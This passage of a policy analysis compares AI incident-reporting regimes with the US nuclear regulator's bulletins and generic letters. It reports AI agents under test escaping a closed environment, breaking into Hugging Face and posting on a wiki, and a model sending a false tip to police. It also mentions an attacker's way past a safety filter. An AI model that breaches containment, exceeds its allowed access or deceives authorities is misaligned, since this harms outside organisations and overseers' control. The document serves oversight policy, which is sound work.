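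SB 53 also does little to pass lessons on to other developers. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and combined, and no other developer has to respond to it. The summary may be useful to legislators, but it would come too late and with too little detail for a developer to learn from it that its testing supplier had left a connection open.

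New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline. Once the act takes effect, which is due to happen on 1 January 2027, large developers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred, so the deadline would have been little use in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff had seen the evidence but not understood it.

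### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Providers do not have to report near misses separately.

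The Hugging Face breach looks like a cybersecurity breach, but the wiki posts don't fit neatly into any of these categories, as The Next Web points out. The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased research model led the July breach. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which may weaken any argument that the whole event falls outside the law.

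The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and information, a power that resembles the NRC's 50.54(f) request. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a company that refuses or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, so it need not rely on what the company reports.

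This power is narrower than the NRC's in one respect. The Commission may ask for what it needs to judge whether a provider complies with the Act, whereas the NRC may ask for what it needs to decide whether to change a licence. After an incident at one provider, the Commission could still put the same questions to several. If they all answered, the result would be much like that of a bulletin. The Act does not require the Commission to do this, or to share lessons from one provider's report with the others.

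### Federal practices and the White House task force

US federal agencies have defined the problem more precisely than the state laws have. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA protects civilian networks. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

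The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach limits set by its operator. The event qualifies whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is not primarily a control incident. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

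By these definitions, what an OpenAI team saw in late May was at least a near miss and probably an incident. The Irregular cases are less clear. Anthropic regards its own mainly as operational failures, because the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were. But the agencies say a control incident can involve, for example, exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error, so they could reasonably count these cases too.

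The reporting stage has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that developers can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Other developers would learn of an event mainly through public sharing. The practices are voluntary, so nobody has to report an event or respond to someone else's report.

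The White House has used stronger language. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. As Hoefer describes it, the task force's remit is wider than that of the three agencies and includes cases where people make a model misbehave. In early November it was still undecided whether the process would share any information with other developers. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice published that month, lists incident information sharing among the activities for future work.

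### What a company promises on its own

After the wiki episode, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six new reports of its models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag a case for the company's safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. Security or legal obligations can also delay the details. An employee who wants to disclose a case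 but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI says it will lean towards disclosure even when it is unsure how much an event matters, so near misses can qualify. In this respect its policy goes further than any of the laws. One of the six reports describes models exchanging requests and answers through an internal system, the kind of early sign that went unheeded before July. However, a break-in at another company would fall under the slowest track, and OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards.

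A publication deadline also has no effect until someone notices the event. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, the company detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

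Compared with the nuclear path, the AI channels are weakest at turning reports into warnings. Governments are acquiring ways to receive reports, but none is required to turn any report into a notice to every developer. The posts that do reach everyone come from the companies involved, which decide what to include.

| Channel | Report | Screen | Notify all | Require an answer | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
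| NRC | By telephone within hours, in writing within 60 days | NRC staff | Yes, by generic communication | Yes, under oath if the NRC demands it | Inspections, where the NRC chooses |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary, no stated deadline | Members decide what to share, within three categories | Participating members only | No | No |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Not from other developers | Penalties for failing to report |
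| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty to notify each developer | Not from other developers | Penalties for failing to report |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | No duty to do so | Yes, from any provider the Commission asks | The Commission can evaluate models |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary, near misses included | The three agencies can receive reports | Through voluntary publication | No | No outside check on reports |
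| White House task force | "Immediately", process in design | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| OpenAI's policy | Public post in 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | OpenAI's own staff | Yes, by publication | No | No outside check required |

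## Proposals to adapt the nuclear system to AI, and the objections

Researchers and industry groups have proposed several ways for AI developers to learn from one another's incidents. Some proposals draw on nuclear power and some on aviation, but no published proposal appears to be modeled on the NRC's bulletins, generic letters or information notices. Writers who look at the NRC have mostly studied how plants report events and how the agency changes its rules afterwards. They say little about the step in between, when the NRC tells the other plants and asks whether they have the same problem.

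### What the proposals take from nuclear power

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a US system in three phases. Before releasing a model, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. After release, any event that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident, and the developer must tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency response. Later it can investigate the cause, with access to the model and the developer's documents, and require all relevant developers to improve their safety procedures.

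Ortega's definition is this broad partly because it follows the NRC's example. In 2024 a Connecticut nuclear plant reported that its secondary containment, a barrier against the release of radiation, had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Ortega wants AI developers to report near misses like this too.

In Ortega's worked example, an attacker gets a model to help write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer reports this after six hours, and the agency finds that the attacker had a new way past a safety filter. The agency then requires developers to test future models against similar tricks, but it never asks the other developers whether their current models have the same weakness, as the NRC would normally do with a bulletin. This seems a real omission, because the answers would help the agency judge whether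 a new requirement was worth the cost. Ortega wants requirements to be proportionate but leaves open who would decide that, whereas the backfit rule provides a test for reactors.

Ortega's system also starts only when a model is released, so it might have missed the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which an unreleased OpenAI model led. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief for the research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but Kara points out that EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons.

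Kara also wants developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they do and a way to share the lessons across the industry. This is the proposal most like the NRC's path from notice to closure, but a fix plan comes from the company that had the incident, while a bulletin gets an answer from every company that might have the same fault. Kara also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and a requirement that agents be easier to trace to their developers, which would help with both fix plans and bulletins. In July, after Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, at least five days passed before it learned whose agent it was.

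*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries. It describes a full learning cycle in which people investigate and analyze a reported incident, change a practice, and monitor whether the change works. AI researchers have not yet agreed on methods for most of these steps.

Their nuclear case covers the NRC's public safety hotline and mandatory event reports, and they label neither as a learning system. They apply that label to three International Atomic Energy Agency systems through which governments share lessons about power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Their classification of the NRC's event reports is fair if the reports are considered alone, but the NRC also uses them to write notices for other plants. Leaving out those notices makes the agency look more like a pure enforcer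 than it is.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine tend not to volunteer information. This is why NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them for enforcement, with some exceptions. NASA has received more than two million reports since the system began in 1975. The rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 US railroads took part, and some of those later withdrew.

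In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, where industry bodies helped improve safety. They argue that AI companies can use their own expertise to reduce risks without excessive burdens. Five of their seven recommendations are for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators.

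An AI consortium may lack one advantage that INPO had, which was its members' fear that a single accident could ruin them all. As Camacho notes, the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan spurred Germany to give up nuclear power. No AI incident has had an effect like that, so AI companies may have less reason to tell their rivals about mistakes.

### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The industry's newest proposal takes aviation as its model. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance produced the draft, and the foundation names Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, Red Hat and CrowdStrike as members that helped write it. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by then, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity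 Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

A member whose AI system caused an incident would have to meet a series of deadlines, which TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* sets out:

- at once, tell the affected organisation;
- within 72 hours, tell customers whose data may be exposed;
- within four business days, file a confidential report with the exchange;
- within 30 days, publish preliminary findings;
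- within 90 days, report on progress with repairs.

The exchange would study reports for recurring failures and could publish tests and detection rules. Its reviews would cover suppliers and test environments as well as models, so the open internet connection at Irregular, which tested models for several developers, would fit its scope better than that of the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. However, all these deadlines apply to the organisation that had the incident, and a member that received a warning would not have to report how it responded.

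SAFE was still a draft in August. TinyFish noted that it had no governance structure, had not been formally adopted, and lacked the protections behind aviation reporting, such as an independent body to hold the data and immunity from enforcement. None of the five companies named as drafters is among the four developers whose agents broke into other organisations this year. Those four developers have the most to report, and joining without legal protection would be riskiest for them.

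### An illustration: three notices after the July breach

The following notices are invented. They show how a regulator might have used each of the NRC's main instruments after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, and which existing body could send something similar today.

| | Information notice | Bulletin | Generic letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 July | 31 July, the day after Anthropic published its findings | Draft in September, final version in November |
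| Addressees | Frontier developers and the firms that test their models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, with a copy to testing firms |
| Facts shared | Agents under test got out of a closed environment and broke into another company | The same, plus Anthropic's discovery that a supplier's tests had an open internet connection | Common causes found in the answers to the bulletin, without company names |
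| Questions asked | None, but recipients should consider whether it could happen to them | Has this happened to you, and how did you look? | How do you isolate and monitor tests, and will you adopt the listed precautions or propose others? |
| Deadline | None | 15 days for first answers, 60 for full ones | 90 days after the final version |
| Form of answer | None | Written statement under oath | Written statement under oath, with any commitments |
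| Check | None | Staff compare answers with suppliers' records | Outside evaluators visit some developers, and staff track each one until closure |
| Who could send it today | CISA | The European Commission's AI Office | NIST, with CISA and the NSA |
| What the sender lacks | A duty on developers to supply the facts under the agencies' voluntary AI practices | A clear right to ask about research before a model reaches the market | Power under those practices to require a reply or inspect |

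The information notice would have been the easiest to send and probably the least useful, since OpenAI's public post already contained the main warning. A notice would have been more useful in late May, when an OpenAI team first saw an agent break the rules, but no outside body knew about that. The Frontier Model Forum could also circulate such a notice, though only to its members. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that self-regulatory bodies cannot bind companies that stay out or people who adapt freely available models.

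The bulletin would have added more. Its deadlines are the ones the NRC set in 2002 after the discovery at Davis-Besse, and its questions might read:

- Since 1 January 2026, has any agent under test reached, written to or entered a system that you did not intend it to use? Include cases in which nobody was harmed.
- Which sets of test records do you hold, how did you search each one, and which have you not searched?
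- Who runs your test environments, and who confirmed that each was closed to the internet?
- Which affected organisations have you told, and when?

What developers disclosed would depend largely on the bulletin's wording. If it asked only about "break-ins", OpenAI could have left out its agents' posts on a German wiki. If it asked about "unauthorised" actions, a developer could reply that its agent had orders to attack and merely had the wrong target. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear requests from the US road safety regulator. Some denied that a fault concerned safety, and one of them later issued a recall for that fault.

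First answers would have been due on 15 August. By then, Google would have had to tell the regulator about its agents' May break-ins, about five weeks before it confirmed them publicly. Anthropic's first answer might have been incomplete, because its July search missed the records of a January incident. The question about records would have made such a gap easier to spot, and Anthropic could have corrected it in the full answer, due on 29 September.

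The European Commission could send these questions to several providers at once, but they would not have to answer under oath. A provider might also argue that the AI Act does not cover tests on unreleased models.

The generic letter would address the slower problem of how developers should run dangerous tests. Before each test, someone outside the team that built the test environment might have to confirm that the environment was closed, and unexpected messages between agents might have to trigger an alert. A comment period would let testing firms and smaller developers object to precautions that would not work. NIST could run that process now, but a developer could ignore the final letter without giving a reason.

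### Whether the NRC's methods fit AI developers

The most basic objection is that the NRC can demand sworn answers because it can change or revoke an operating licence, and AI developers hold no such licence. A US agency without that power over an AI developer could collect worrying answers but could not act on them.

A legislature could replace parts of this arrangement without licensing AI. The EU already uses fines to enforce its requests for information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, suggests something like a bond for a voluntary scheme, which developers would pay in advance and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. A regulator also needs to know which developers to contact. In July 2026, *congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a bill called the FRONTIER Act that would create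 a public federal registry of large frontier developers and require incident reports within 72 hours. With a registry and fines, a regulator could get answers much as the NRC does. It would need a further power, like the one Ortega proposes, to make developers act on those answers.

Critics also doubt that lessons from one AI system carry over to another. Reactors of the same design may run for decades, while developers build different models and replace them often. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics object that AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology and develops fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

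The companies involved in this summer's incidents had different models, but several used the same testing firm, and the same open connection caused trouble for more than one of them. Notices about suppliers, monitoring and test environments would probably stay useful through several generations of models, though notices about a particular model's behaviour might not. Wei and Heim point out that a company can often patch a security flaw, while unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove. The objection is strongest against the generic letter, since a developer might have replaced its models before the comment and reply periods had both ended.

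### Secrets, lawsuits and competition

A detailed notice could give away trade secrets or show attackers what to try. Wei and Heim accept that sharing security weaknesses is risky, but they consider sharing safety hazards critical to learning. The Hugging Face case involved both a security weakness and a safety hazard. A regulator could send the details only to the developers concerned, as the NRC can with threat warnings, and publish a shorter version after they had fixed the weakness. Removing names would protect companies less in AI than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one had the incident.

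Lawyers may worry more about how a candid answer could be used in court. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, leaving less to search after a bulletin. IAPS therefore proposes safe harbours, which would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme, and Kara recommends piloting them.

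A safe harbour should be narrow. It could stop a claimant from using a developer's answer as evidence while still letting the claimant sue over the harm and prove it with other evidence. It should not cover false answers, because immunity for the misleading letters about Davis-Besse would have removed the main reason to believe anyone's reply.

Competition law raises a different problem, because rivals that meet to discuss safety could also coordinate prices or release dates. Wei and Heim list how antitrust law treats safety information among the questions for policymakers to consider. The Frontier Model Forum already uses legal arrangements to manage this risk. A government notice would reduce it further, because each developer would answer the regulator separately and the regulator would decide what to pass on. The regulator would still have to keep commercial plans out of what it circulated.

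The Frontier Model Forum argues more broadly that voluntary sharing should be kept separate from compulsory reporting. Sharing goes both ways and depends on trust, and the Forum warns that confusing it with reporting could produce rules that are hard to enforce and damage cooperation. The Forum's members have an interest in this view because they would have to answer a regulator's questions, but Wei and Heim's evidence on learning and accountability supports much of it.

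The nuclear industry separates voluntary sharing from regulation by having both INPO and the NRC. An AI regulator could do the same by asking developers what happened in their own systems, but never what they told the Forum. Some tension would remain, because a company that described a near miss to its rivals might later have to describe it under oath. But the failed railway scheme shows that promising confidentiality does not guarantee participation, so relying on voluntary sharing alone also seems risky.

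### Whether notices would hold the industry back

Some critics fear that NRC-style regulation would make AI development slow and expensive. The research institute RAND examined seven US systems for enforcing security rules, including the nuclear industry's, and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness. It also questioned whether self-regulation would be adequate, given the competitive pressure on AI companies.

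Complaints about the NRC usually concern the time and money it takes to license a reactor, but a government could send notices to AI developers without approving their models in advance. Bulletins are also hard to blame for slowing the nuclear industry, since the NRC issued none between July 2012 and March 2024. Still, answering a bulletin takes work, and a 15-day deadline would be harder for a small company to meet than for Google. A regulator could limit bulletins to the largest developers and, like the NRC, explain in writing why each request is worth the effort.

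Duplication may be the more likely burden. Wei and Heim cite a count of 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them overlapping. Regulators in California, New York, Washington and Brussels could similarly question an AI developer about the same breach, each with its own deadline and definitions. They could avoid some of this duplication by agreeing on common questions and accepting the same answers.
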